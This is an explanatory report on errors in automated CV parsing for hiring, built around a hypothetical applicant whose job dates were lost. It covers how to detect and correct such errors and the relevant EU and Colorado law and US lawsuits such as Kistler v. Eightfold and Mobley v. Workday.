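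Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets more often. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that there was no target, but their ability to tell a target from other objects did not reliably change. The effect was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Recruiters seldom get such feedback, so they may be less affected. The average effect may also be too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

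Some kinds of parsing error are much rarer than others. Even if 2% of all fields are wrong, a reviewer might see dates attached to the wrong job only once in several hundred records. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

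Wolfe's group tried several remedies, but only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They added short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, though this also produced more false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to answer more slowly. An employer could imitate the successful remedy by occasionally giving reviewers a batch of practice records with planted errors, then showing them what they missed.

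Haste may cause some of these misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses are easily reduced by letting people correct a response. This supports including an undo button, particularly on a screen where one key confirms a whole page.

All these search experiments used images. Checking a record is different because the reviewer usually knows which two things to compare and does not have to hunt for a target in a cluttered image. The experiments therefore make it likely that reviewers' attention will slip when nearly every field is right, but they do not measure how many parsing errors a recruiter would miss.

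### Sampling, a second parser and re-entry

An employer that cannot check everything carefully can check a random sample. This measures the error rate but corrects only the records in the sample. In the example above, 900 fields went unflagged and six of them were wrong. A reviewer who checked 200 of the 900 would have about a 22% chance of finding no errors, and the employer might then conclude that the scores were reliable. Samples are more informative when they concentrate on the records most likely to be wrong or where an error would do the most harm, such as those from CVs with columns or from applicants whom a filter has rejected.

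A second parser can check every record, and a person then looks only at the fields where the two disagree. If the second parser disagreed with the first on 80% of the six unflagged errors, reviewers would see 18.8 of the 20 errors instead of 14. If they caught 80% of those, about five errors would remain instead of 8.8.

This works only if the parsers make different mistakes. Kumar's system reads each invoice in two ways. In one, the model is asked for the value of a named field, and it tends to invent one if the field is absent. In the other, the model is asked to scan the document and list what it finds, and it tends to miss details that do not stand out. A value that appears only in the first reading is suspect. Adding the second reading raised the AUC from 0.91 to 0.93, while asking the same question five times gave an AUC of only 0.74. Similarly, a second parser that received Lind's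 text in the same wrong order might lose the same dates, but one that worked from an image of the page would have a better chance of finding them.

Given the results of the student experiments, the most reliable check is probably to re-enter only the few fields that decide the outcome. The reviewer sees the CV without the parsed record and types in the start and end dates of each job, and the software compares the two versions. Because the reviewer works from the CV, an omission by the parser shows up as a mismatch. The form should start empty, because if it listed the jobs the parser had found and asked only for their dates, the reviewer could easily overlook a job the parser had missed.

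Retyping dates for every applicant would use up much of the time that parsing saves. An employer could instead retype them only for applicants the experience filter is about to reject. If 200 of 1,000 applicants fail the filter and retyping takes a minute for each, the work takes a little over three hours. For Lind, the reviewer types four dates, which give a total of 72 months of experience. The parsed record has 36, so the software reports a mismatch before the rejection goes out.

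## Correcting a field and redoing what depended on it

Finding the mismatch in Lind's dates helps her only if someone changes the record and acts on the change. Correcting a field means changing it to match the CV. This definition is deliberately narrow, to exclude changes that may help an applicant but leave the error in the database.

Lind could rearrange her CV in one column and upload it again. The parser might then read every date, but the employer might also keep the old record. A recruiter could raise her score by hand, or reverse the rejection and invite her to interview. Either would help her with this vacancy, but not in later searches of the database. Adding a course she finished last week would be an update rather than a correction, because the course wasn't on the CV she sent.

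### What one edit has to set off

A recruiter opens Lind's record, types January 2021 and December 2023 into the empty date fields, and saves. The system should log the original values (here, two blanks) and the new ones, with the recruiter's name, the time and the reason for the change. Searches and filters should use only the new values.

The log makes it possible to undo a bad edit. Suppose the recruiter types 2012 instead of 2021. The second job then lasts twelve years and overlaps the whole of the first, so a method that counts overlapping jobs once gives a total of 144 months. Lind still passes the filter, so the result would not reveal the mistake. The log also preserves what the record contained when the filter rejected her, which a reviewer needs to explain the rejection. If recruiters record whether they were fixing an extraction error or entering an update, the employer can also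 count the parser's errors accurately.

Lind's two dates affect everything that the software worked out from them:

| Item | Before the edit | After the edit | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second job's dates | Blank | January 2021 to December 2023 | The recruiter types them in |
| Total experience | 36 months | 72 months | The software recalculates the total |
| Five-year filter | Fail | Pass | The software applies the rule again |
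| Match score | Based on 36 months | Based on 72 months | The software scores her again |
| Rejection | Sent | Reopened | A person reconsiders it and tells her the result |

An employer should not assume that any later step will happen automatically. The total often comes from the parser, and if the applicant tracking system stores it as a plain number, editing the dates will not change it. Parsing the CV again would probably repeat the error and could overwrite the correction, so the system should lock fields that a person has edited. The filter will not run again if it acts only when an applicant submits the form, as Ashby's rejection rules do. Lind could then have 72 months on her record and remain rejected until a recruiter moved her back.

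By then, the employer may have filled its interview slots. Suppose it interviewed the top 50 of 200 applicants, and Lind's corrected score would have put her 30th. If the recruiter considers her only for slots that are still free, she will miss out on an interview because of the parser's error, even after the correction. A fairer test is whether she would have been interviewed if the record had been right at the time. She would have been, so the employer should offer a 51st interview. If it has already hired someone, it can at least tell her what happened and consider her for the next vacancy.

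A parser that lost the dates from Lind's two-column CV has probably lost them from others. If it caused 30 wrongful rejections and only Lind complains, correcting her record leaves the other 29 in place. The employer could search the rejected applicants' records for jobs without dates, compare those records with the original CVs, correct any errors, and run the filter again on the corrected records.

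### Recruiters and applicants as correctors

Recruiters can compare any record with its CV, but the records they open are usually unrepresentative. Suppose the parser understates the experience of 40 applicants who meet the five-year requirement and overstates that of 40 who do not. The filter rejects the first 40 and passes the other 40. If recruiters open only the applications that passed and notice three-quarters of the errors, they will correct 30 records. Those 30 applicants then lose their places, while the 40 wrongly rejected applicants, who are in Lind's position, stay rejected. This would happen even if every recruiter were careful and fair.

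Recruiters may also be readier to fix an error for an applicant they favour, such as one a colleague has recommended. They may check the CV when that person's record has a gap, but treat the same gap in a stranger's record as a weakness. Direct evidence from hiring is thin, but research on record-keeping makes this plausible. In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies of mistakes in recording data. People recorded about 1% of observations wrongly, and about two-thirds of their mistakes favoured the result they expected, compared with the half that chance would produce. An employer could check its edit log for a similar pattern by comparing how often recruiters correct the records of recommended applicants and of everyone else.

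Lind knows her own dates, but even if she can see the record, she may not realise that total experience is the field that matters. She is also more likely to report errors that hurt her. If the parser had given her twelve years of experience, she might not have mentioned it.

The best evidence that people can find errors in their own files comes from credit reports. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission described a study in which about 1,000 consumers reviewed their full credit reports with expert help. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and about one in five had a report changed after disputing it. An applicant checking a pre-filled form doesn't see the whole file and has no one to explain it, so she would probably find a smaller share of the errors.

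Applicants can also add false claims, and a form that displays the five-year requirement might tempt some to change a date to meet it. The employer can limit this by comparing each edit with the original CV. If Lind enters January 2021, the software can find that date in her CV and a recruiter can confirm that it belongs to the second job. If she enters January 2019, which appears nowhere in the CV, the software can store it as a new statement from her and prompt her for an explanation. The comparison will not expose a false claim that was already in the CV.

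Recruiters and applicants tend to miss different errors, so it makes sense for applicants to propose changes and recruiters to confirm them. The applicant's screen should show the calculated total as well as the separate fields. Lind might miss two empty boxes but would probably notice "Total experience: 3 years".

### Legal rights to correction

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. What counts as accurate depends partly on the purpose of the data. Missing dates matter much more when a filter uses them than when they sit in an archive that nobody searches. Applicants also have a right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data rectified and incomplete data completed. The UK has kept both articles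 in its own version of the regulation.

These rights also cover errors in the CV itself. If Lind had typed the wrong year and the parser had copied it correctly, the data about her would still be inaccurate, and she could ask the employer to rectify it.

The employer normally has a month to respond, and a vacancy may close sooner, so Lind can also use Article 18 to ask the employer to restrict use of the disputed data while checking it. Under Article 19, the employer must pass a correction on to anyone it has given the data to, such as another company in its group, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But Article 16 does not itself oblige the employer to reconsider a rejection.

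Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives rejected applicants two rights if automated decision-making technology materially influenced the decision. They can ask for instructions on obtaining their personal data and correcting anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" that the employer used. They can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration of the decision. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but the new statute lifts that exclusion for this right to correction.

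Reconsideration is the weaker of the two rights because employers have to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with thousands of rejected applicants might correct Lind's dates but argue that reconsidering her case would not be commercially reasonable. The statute also does not expressly require the reviewer to use the corrected data. Its definition of meaningful human review largely makes up for this, since the reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence that is available and must not default to the system's output. Lind's CV is primary evidence and shows both jobs, whether or not the record has been corrected.

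The statute requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the state published a draft on 11 August and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, so the final wording may differ. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, the draft would require employers to correct the data in their existing systems and, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome until they had done so. For Lind, this could mean keeping her application open while the employer checked her dates. Employers could ask for supporting documents but would have to explain why they needed them. An employer can check for an extraction error using the CV it already has.

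An applicant also needs to know what to correct. The statute gives employers 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the technology's role in it. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would also require them to give the principal reasons. A reference to the employer's "internal standards" would be too vague, but one of the draft's examples treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. Lind might therefore learn that she was rejected for lack of experience without learning that her record showed only three years. She would have a better chance of finding the error if the three-year total counted as an inference, because the notice would then have to identify the inference and the data behind it.

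### Facts and evaluations

Colorado's right to correction does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", probably because a correction needs something to check the data against. Lind's CV shows when her second job began, but no document shows that her match score should be 4.1 instead of 3.2. If applicants could correct their own scores, each could claim a higher one. Lind can still correct the dates behind the score and ask a person to reconsider the decision.

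European law makes a similar distinction. In Nowak (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The candidate could not use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, but the data would be inaccurate if, for example, a mix-up of scripts had attributed one candidate's answers to another. On this reasoning, Lind could not insist that a recruiter rate her more highly, but she could object to an assessment based on someone else's dates.

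Some fields are harder to classify. Total experience is a fact once the employer has chosen a method, because anyone who applies it to the same dates will get the same number. "Years of relevant experience" also depends on which jobs count. Suppose a vacancy requires experience in hotel management, and Lind was a hotel receptionist in her first job and a duty manager in her second. If the second job's dates are missing, the software gives her no relevant experience. Restoring the dates raises the figure to three years, which is clearly a correction.

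Lind may then argue that she has six years of relevant experience because she often ran the front desk alone as a receptionist. She would need a decision review to settle this, since the dispute is about how to judge the job. But if the employer's written rule had counted any hotel job as relevant experience, three years would be a factual error. A useful test for a factual error is whether two careful people with the same CV and written rule would have to reach the same answer.

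It is less clear whether the Colorado statute requires employers to correct inferred skills. Suppose Lind's CV says she "prepared the monthly staff budget". The parser adds "budgeting", which the CV supports, and "financial modelling", which is a guess. The statute's list of things that employers need not correct does not mention inferences or classifications, although the statute elsewhere refers to a "classification, prediction, or other inference". Lind could argue that legislators deliberately left inferred facts open to correction. The employer could reply that a guess about her abilities is an opinion or a prediction and is therefore exempt.

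Lind's argument is stronger if the database lists financial modelling among her skills without a label, because a recruiter would wrongly assume she had claimed it. If the entry is marked as a software estimate, it looks more like a prediction. Employers can avoid most such disputes by labelling inferred skills and letting applicants delete them. Allowing deletion carries little risk, since few people have a reason to remove a skill they have.

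### Kistler v. Eightfold

A lawsuit in California could give job applicants rights against the companies that score them, as well as against employers. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold collects information that applicants never put in their applications, including social media profiles and location data. Eightfold then allegedly ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", and employers often discard those with low scores before anyone reads their applications.

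Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law that covers employment background checks as well as credit reports. They also rely on a similar California statute and the state's unfair competition law. The National Law Review points out that they do not have to show that the scores were biased, only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures. Damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum in a class action.

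The case depends on two linked definitions. A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that someone uses or expects to use to decide eligibility for employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply such reports to third parties. Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold meets the definition of an agency because it draws on public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, evaluates applicants with its own model, and sells the results to employers.

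They also cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The Bureau said a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if it produced scores using data from sources other than the employer receiving the scores. This support is weaker than it appears in the complaint because the Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes.

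Rumage (2026) reports in *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* that companies like Eightfold may have to follow the same rules as background-check companies if the plaintiffs win. Under those rules, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The applicant can dispute an item with the agency, which must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. The agency must then correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

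The main advantage for an applicant like Lind would be seeing the report before the rejection, whereas Colorado's explanation can arrive a month after it. But the FCRA sets no fixed waiting period for the employer, and does not require it to change its decision after the agency corrects the report. Some outputs would also be hard to dispute. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which no document could prove or disprove.

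Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". The company moved the case to a federal court in San Francisco, then asked the judge to dismiss it. It argued that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July reply, described in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports.

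The lawyer Jon Polenberg agrees that the suit would stretch the law too far. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), he argues that the suit wrongly treats the builders of a tool as reporting agencies, and that legislators should deal with the problem instead. Colorado has passed a law to do this, but it does not help applicants elsewhere.

An earlier decision by the same federal court, the Northern District of California, gives Eightfold some support. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), job applicants objected to a LinkedIn feature that found people who had worked at the same company as an applicant at the same time, so that an employer could ask them for references. The judge dismissed the claim, holding that the results were not consumer reports, partly because the job histories came from LinkedIn's dealings with its own members. The FCRA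 exempts reports that contain only information about such direct dealings, and the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) identifies this exemption as a possible defence for Eightfold. The comparison is imperfect because LinkedIn's feature listed possible referees, while Eightfold's score assesses the applicant.

The main factual dispute is therefore where Eightfold's data come from. At this stage, a judge generally has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Eightfold's denial that it uses outside sources may not be enough to end the case. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what they allege. The question was still open on 1 October 2026, when Mills (2026) reviewed the pending cases in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

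Even if the plaintiffs win, it might not help Lind. If her employer's parser only copied her CV into fields and added up the months, its vendor would look much more like a supplier of an internal tool, which is how Eightfold describes itself. A vendor that used its other customers' CVs to train a model for scoring her would be closer to the companies the Bureau described in 2024.

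## When a parsed record influences a hiring decision

A vendor or employer may describe parsing as clerical work, in which the software organises information and people make the decisions. This description has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 both make exceptions for tools that only prepare or organise information. Whether the description is accurate depends mainly on how the employer uses the parsed record.

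One way to test whether a parsed record influences a hiring decision is to change the record, keep the CV the same, and see whether the outcome changes. Lind's CV shows 72 months of experience. If an employer would treat her the same way whether her record showed 72 months or 36, the record does not influence that decision.

### Four uses of the same record

In the mildest set-up, the software doesn't filter out or rank applicants, and a recruiter opens every application and sees the parsed fields beside the CV. A recruiter who reads the CV will see both of Lind's jobs, so the missing dates make no difference. But if the screen shows "Total experience: 3 years" in large type and the CV opens only after a click, a recruiter with a minute for each application may rely on the total.

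A search for people with at least five years' experience leaves Lind out without rejecting her, so she has no decision to contest and probably doesn't know about the search. The recruiter may judge everyone in the results carefully but have no reason to think of her. A search's one advantage is that the recruiter can loosen it. If it produces too few people and the recruiter lowers the minimum to three years, Lind is back in the results.

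A knock-out filter gives a single field the power to decide. Nothing else in Lind's application can make up for her missing months.

A score combines the field with others. Suppose a tool marks applicants out of five, with experience counting for 30% of the total, and gives 5 for 72 months of experience and 2 for 36. The lost dates lower Lind's score by 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9 points, from 4.1 to 3.2. She loses an interview if the employer interviews everyone above 4, but not if it interviews everyone above 3. A recruiter who sees only the 3.2 cannot tell how much of it comes from her experience, so the error is harder to trace than in a filter.

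An employer may use one record in all four ways, so it has to ask about each use separately.

### The argument that parsing is clerical

Set out in full, the argument might run as follows:

1. The parser only copies what the applicant wrote.
2. Copying a CV does not assess anyone.
3. Software that assesses nobody cannot influence who gets the job.
4. In any case, a person with access to the CV makes the decision.

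Parsers copy names and employers from a CV, but they also calculate total experience, assign job titles to standard professions and sometimes add skills that the applicant never listed. The software's additions are mostly reasonable, but the applicant did not write them.

Parsing software can influence a hiring decision without assessing the candidate, by supplying the facts for someone else's rule. A parser that copied Lind's CV exactly, with each item under the right label, would not be assessing her. The parser that lost her dates did not assess her either, but she failed the filter because they were missing.

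The last claim, that a person decides, is true of the side-by-side screen if the recruiter reads the CV. It is false of a filter that rejects applicants before anyone looks at them. It is of little use in a search, because the recruiter could open Lind's CV but has no reason to. When applications are ranked by score, whether the claim is true depends on whether the recruiter opens those near the bottom of the list.

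A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that a clerk typing CVs into a database by hand could also lose Lind's dates, and nobody would say that the clerk had decided anything. On this view, "clerical" describes the type of work, not its effects, and the employer who wrote the five-year rule is responsible for what the rule does. This seems right about responsibility for the rule, but it does not show that the data need no checking. An employer that relied on typists would presumably check their work too. Software also tends to repeat a mistake on every CV with the same layout, which a typist generally does not.

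### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4(a) covers AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and design for human oversight (Article 14), and employers that use them have their own duties (Article 26).

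Article 6(3) may exempt a parser sold to recruiters, even though the parser seems to fall within point 4(a) because it analyses job applications. The exemption covers a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by meeting any one of four conditions, two of which suit parsers: performing a narrow procedural task, or performing a task preparatory to an assessment.

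A vendor could argue that a parser remains exempt whatever the employer later does with the fields. The best evidence for this is recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble. Its examples of narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, which is almost a definition of parsing, and its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing and searching files.

According to the recital, procedural tasks are exempt because they carry only limited risks, which do not grow when someone uses the system in a high-risk setting. But the risk from a lost date does grow, from a nuisance in an archive to Lind missing out on a job because of a knock-out filter. Meeting one condition is still enough if the exemption is read literally, but if it is read in light of its purpose, a parser designed to feed an automatic filter should not qualify.

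The other difficulty is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Copying Lind's dates into fields is not an evaluation, but scoring her suitability clearly is. A calculated total of months lies somewhere between the two, because the calculation is only arithmetic but the employer wants the result in order to judge whether she can do the job. Inferred skills look more like profiling, because the software draws a conclusion about what she can do.

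How the software is packaged may therefore matter as much as what it does. If one product parses CVs and ranks applicants, the whole product profiles them and the exemption does not apply. If a vendor sells the parser separately, it can argue that only the ranking tool is high-risk. The Act does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so a knock-out filter such as "reject anyone under 60 months" is not an AI system by itself. An employer could combine an exempt parser with such a rule and reject Lind automatically without using any high-risk AI. A regulator could respond that the parser and the rule together form one AI system intended to filter applications, an argument that is stronger when the same vendor supplies both.

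A vendor that claims the exemption must document its reasons before putting the product on the market. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of uses that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline. Such guidelines help with interpretation but do not bind the courts.

The Act as first published applied the duties for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. The new date takes effect only when the amending regulation has been published in the Official Journal and has entered into force, and some press reports in August 2026 still gave the original date. An employer relying on the later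 date should confirm it in the current text of Article 113. For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act generally applies only after a significant change to their design.

### SCHUFA and decisions that rely on a score

The GDPR covers some of the cases that the AI Act might miss, because it applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Lind's rejection by the filter fits this description closely. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on contractual necessity or consent, it must let the applicant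 obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result.

After the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), employers that use scores can less easily argue that the software only recommends and a recruiter decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts and gave it to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the figure, it described its method in general terms but withheld the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

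The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would have a gap. The agency, which understands the score, would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender making the formal decision would know little about the score.

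A hiring score from an outside vendor could fall under the same reasoning. Suppose the recruiter rejects all 150 applicants ranked below 50th without opening their applications. The score would be the decision for the purposes of Article 22 because the ranking determined every rejection, even though the recruiter formally made each one.

The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance must be. The court set no percentage, but relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. An employer whose recruiters depart from the ranking in one case out of 200 would be in a weak position, while one whose recruiters depart from it in 60 would have a much better argument. The ruling also leaves open whether it covers a plain fact such as a total of 36 months, since Lind's total is a sum, whereas SCHUFA's figure predicted a person's future behaviour. This hardly matters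 for a knock-out filter, because no person takes part and Article 22 applies to the employer's own decision. It matters more if a recruiter routinely rejects anyone whose profile shows less than five years.

### Colorado's scope

Colorado's statute covers hiring even where no AI is involved. The Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Outputs include scores, rankings and "other information", so a parsed record can qualify. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the statute has no exception for small employers or nonprofits.

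Several exclusions narrow the scope. The exclusion most useful to parser vendors covers a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". The next words, "of administrative processing", may be a slip for "or administrative processing". Read literally, they would limit the exclusion to reviews of paperwork. The word "solely" limits it further, since an employer that shows parsed fields to recruiters and also uses them to filter candidates is not using the tool solely to organise.

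A related exclusion covers the use of ADMT to organise information for human review, if it produces no score, ranking, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Another covers narrow procedural or data-processing tasks, if they do not draw an inference about the person "or materially influence" the decision. This most naturally means that the task must do neither. If avoiding only one were enough, a parser that drew no inferences would be exempt even when its error was the reason Lind did not get the job, which would be strange in a statute built around influence.

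The central test is whether the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whom to select for a job. Its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses are excluded, but the exclusion depends on how the parser is used, so an employer cannot rely on it simply by calling the parser a clerical tool.

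The statute would probably apply to the four set-ups as follows:

| Set-up | Best argument for exclusion | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Fields beside the CV | The tool only presents information for a person to review | Excluded if the recruiter reads the CV and the parser adds no inferences |
| Search | The statute lists "search" among activities that are not consequential decisions | Unclear, because the list also names advertising and content moderation, which suggests consumer search engines |
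| Knock-out filter | The parser only organises dates, and the employer wrote the rule | Covered, because the output constrains who can be selected |
| Score | A recruiter makes the final decision | Usually covered, because the statute names scoring and ranking |

A parser vendor can have duties even if another company's software does the scoring. The statute's definition of a developer includes a business that makes a component designed, marketed or documented for use in a covered system. A vendor whose parser ends up in a hiring tool without the vendor's actual knowledge is not a developer. From 2027, developers must tell employers about known limitations and explain how to carry out human review. For example, a vendor that promotes its parser's total for years of experience as a way to filter candidates, and knows that the parser loses dates from CVs laid out in columns, would have to disclose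 the problem.

### The presumption and how an employer can rebut it

The statute allows the attorney general to write presumptions about material influence. The August draft of the rules offered two versions for comment. According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), the first treated a factor as minor only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An employer could avoid the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. The second allowed an employer to treat a factor as minor if independent factors played a significantly larger role. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, employers would find the second version easier to satisfy with their existing tools and working practices.

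The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if the technology produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The presumption applies even if the employer disagrees with the output or does not follow it, and the employer has to show that the output did not materially influence the decision.

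To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review. Evidence that the decision went against the output also helps. These requirements are closer to the more lenient August version, although Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as warning that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

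In a hiring example in Rule 6.3, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else has no such evidence.

The example is clear about candidates who reach an interview, but most applicants never do. Suppose an employer ranks 200 applicants and interviews 50. Thorough interviews are not evidence of how it treated the other 150. To rebut the presumption for them, the employer would need evidence that someone looked beyond the ranking before rejecting them. If its log shows that a recruiter went through all 200 in 50 minutes, the recruiter spent an average of 15 seconds on each, too little time to read a CV. At four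 minutes each, reviewing all 200 would take more than 13 hours.

For parsed records, much depends on what counts as "other than the ADMT output". A recruiter who ignores Lind's score and carefully reads her parsed profile has looked at more information, but software produced the profile too. If the parser is part of the covered system, the profile is arguably another of its outputs. Reading the original CV would avoid this problem and show the recruiter the missing dates.

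Evidence that the employer decided against the software's output is also of limited use. It fits an applicant whom the software ranked highly and the employer rejected. Lind scored low and was rejected, so the decision in her case agreed with the output. The employer might point to other low-scoring applicants it interviewed, which would suggest that its recruiters can disagree with the software, but not that anyone reconsidered Lind.

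The presumption less clearly covers a filter that nobody monitors, because it depends on the employer reviewing the output. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the August draft expressly covered outputs that constrain a set of options or set a threshold. But the state hardly needs a presumption here, because a filter that rejects an applicant without human involvement affects the outcome by itself and so meets the statutory test directly.

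### Objections and the hold on enforcement

Business groups objected mainly that the rules reach too far and start too soon. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued that the "non-de minimis" threshold is much lower than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Crenshaw (2026) responded to the October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asking the attorney general to narrow the presumption to match the statute and give businesses at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

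The objection to the presumption has some force. The statute requires an output to affect the outcome, while the rules presume that it did once someone has seen it. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score and then do a full review must keep evidence of the review or accept duties meant for employers that rely on the score. The argument for the presumption is that only the employer has this evidence. Lind cannot know whether anyone opened her CV, and without a presumption, the state would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

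The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that industry groups warned of conflicts with existing laws at the same hearing.

The statute applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, but for now the state cannot enforce it. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law that Senate Bill 26-189 later replaced. The US Justice Department joined the suit, and the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars him from investigating or taking other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary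 injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that violations during the period protected by the hold cannot be penalized or investigated. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could not later pursue an employer that ignored Lind's request for human review in January. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, which gives Lind no new right to sue.

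The order gives xAI 28 days from final adoption of the rules to file its request. Counting from 19 November, the deadline would be 17 December 2026. It could be later because, according to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December. Even after the hold ends, an employer will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw, who reports the promise, objects that it is not binding.

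### *Mobley v. Workday*

The hold does not affect discrimination law, which already applies to hiring software. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which is also hearing the Eightfold case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

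In July 2024, the judge allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria in a rote way, which is a tool, from software that takes part in the decision, and this distinction bears directly on parsing. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and that employers had therefore delegated part of their traditional role to it.

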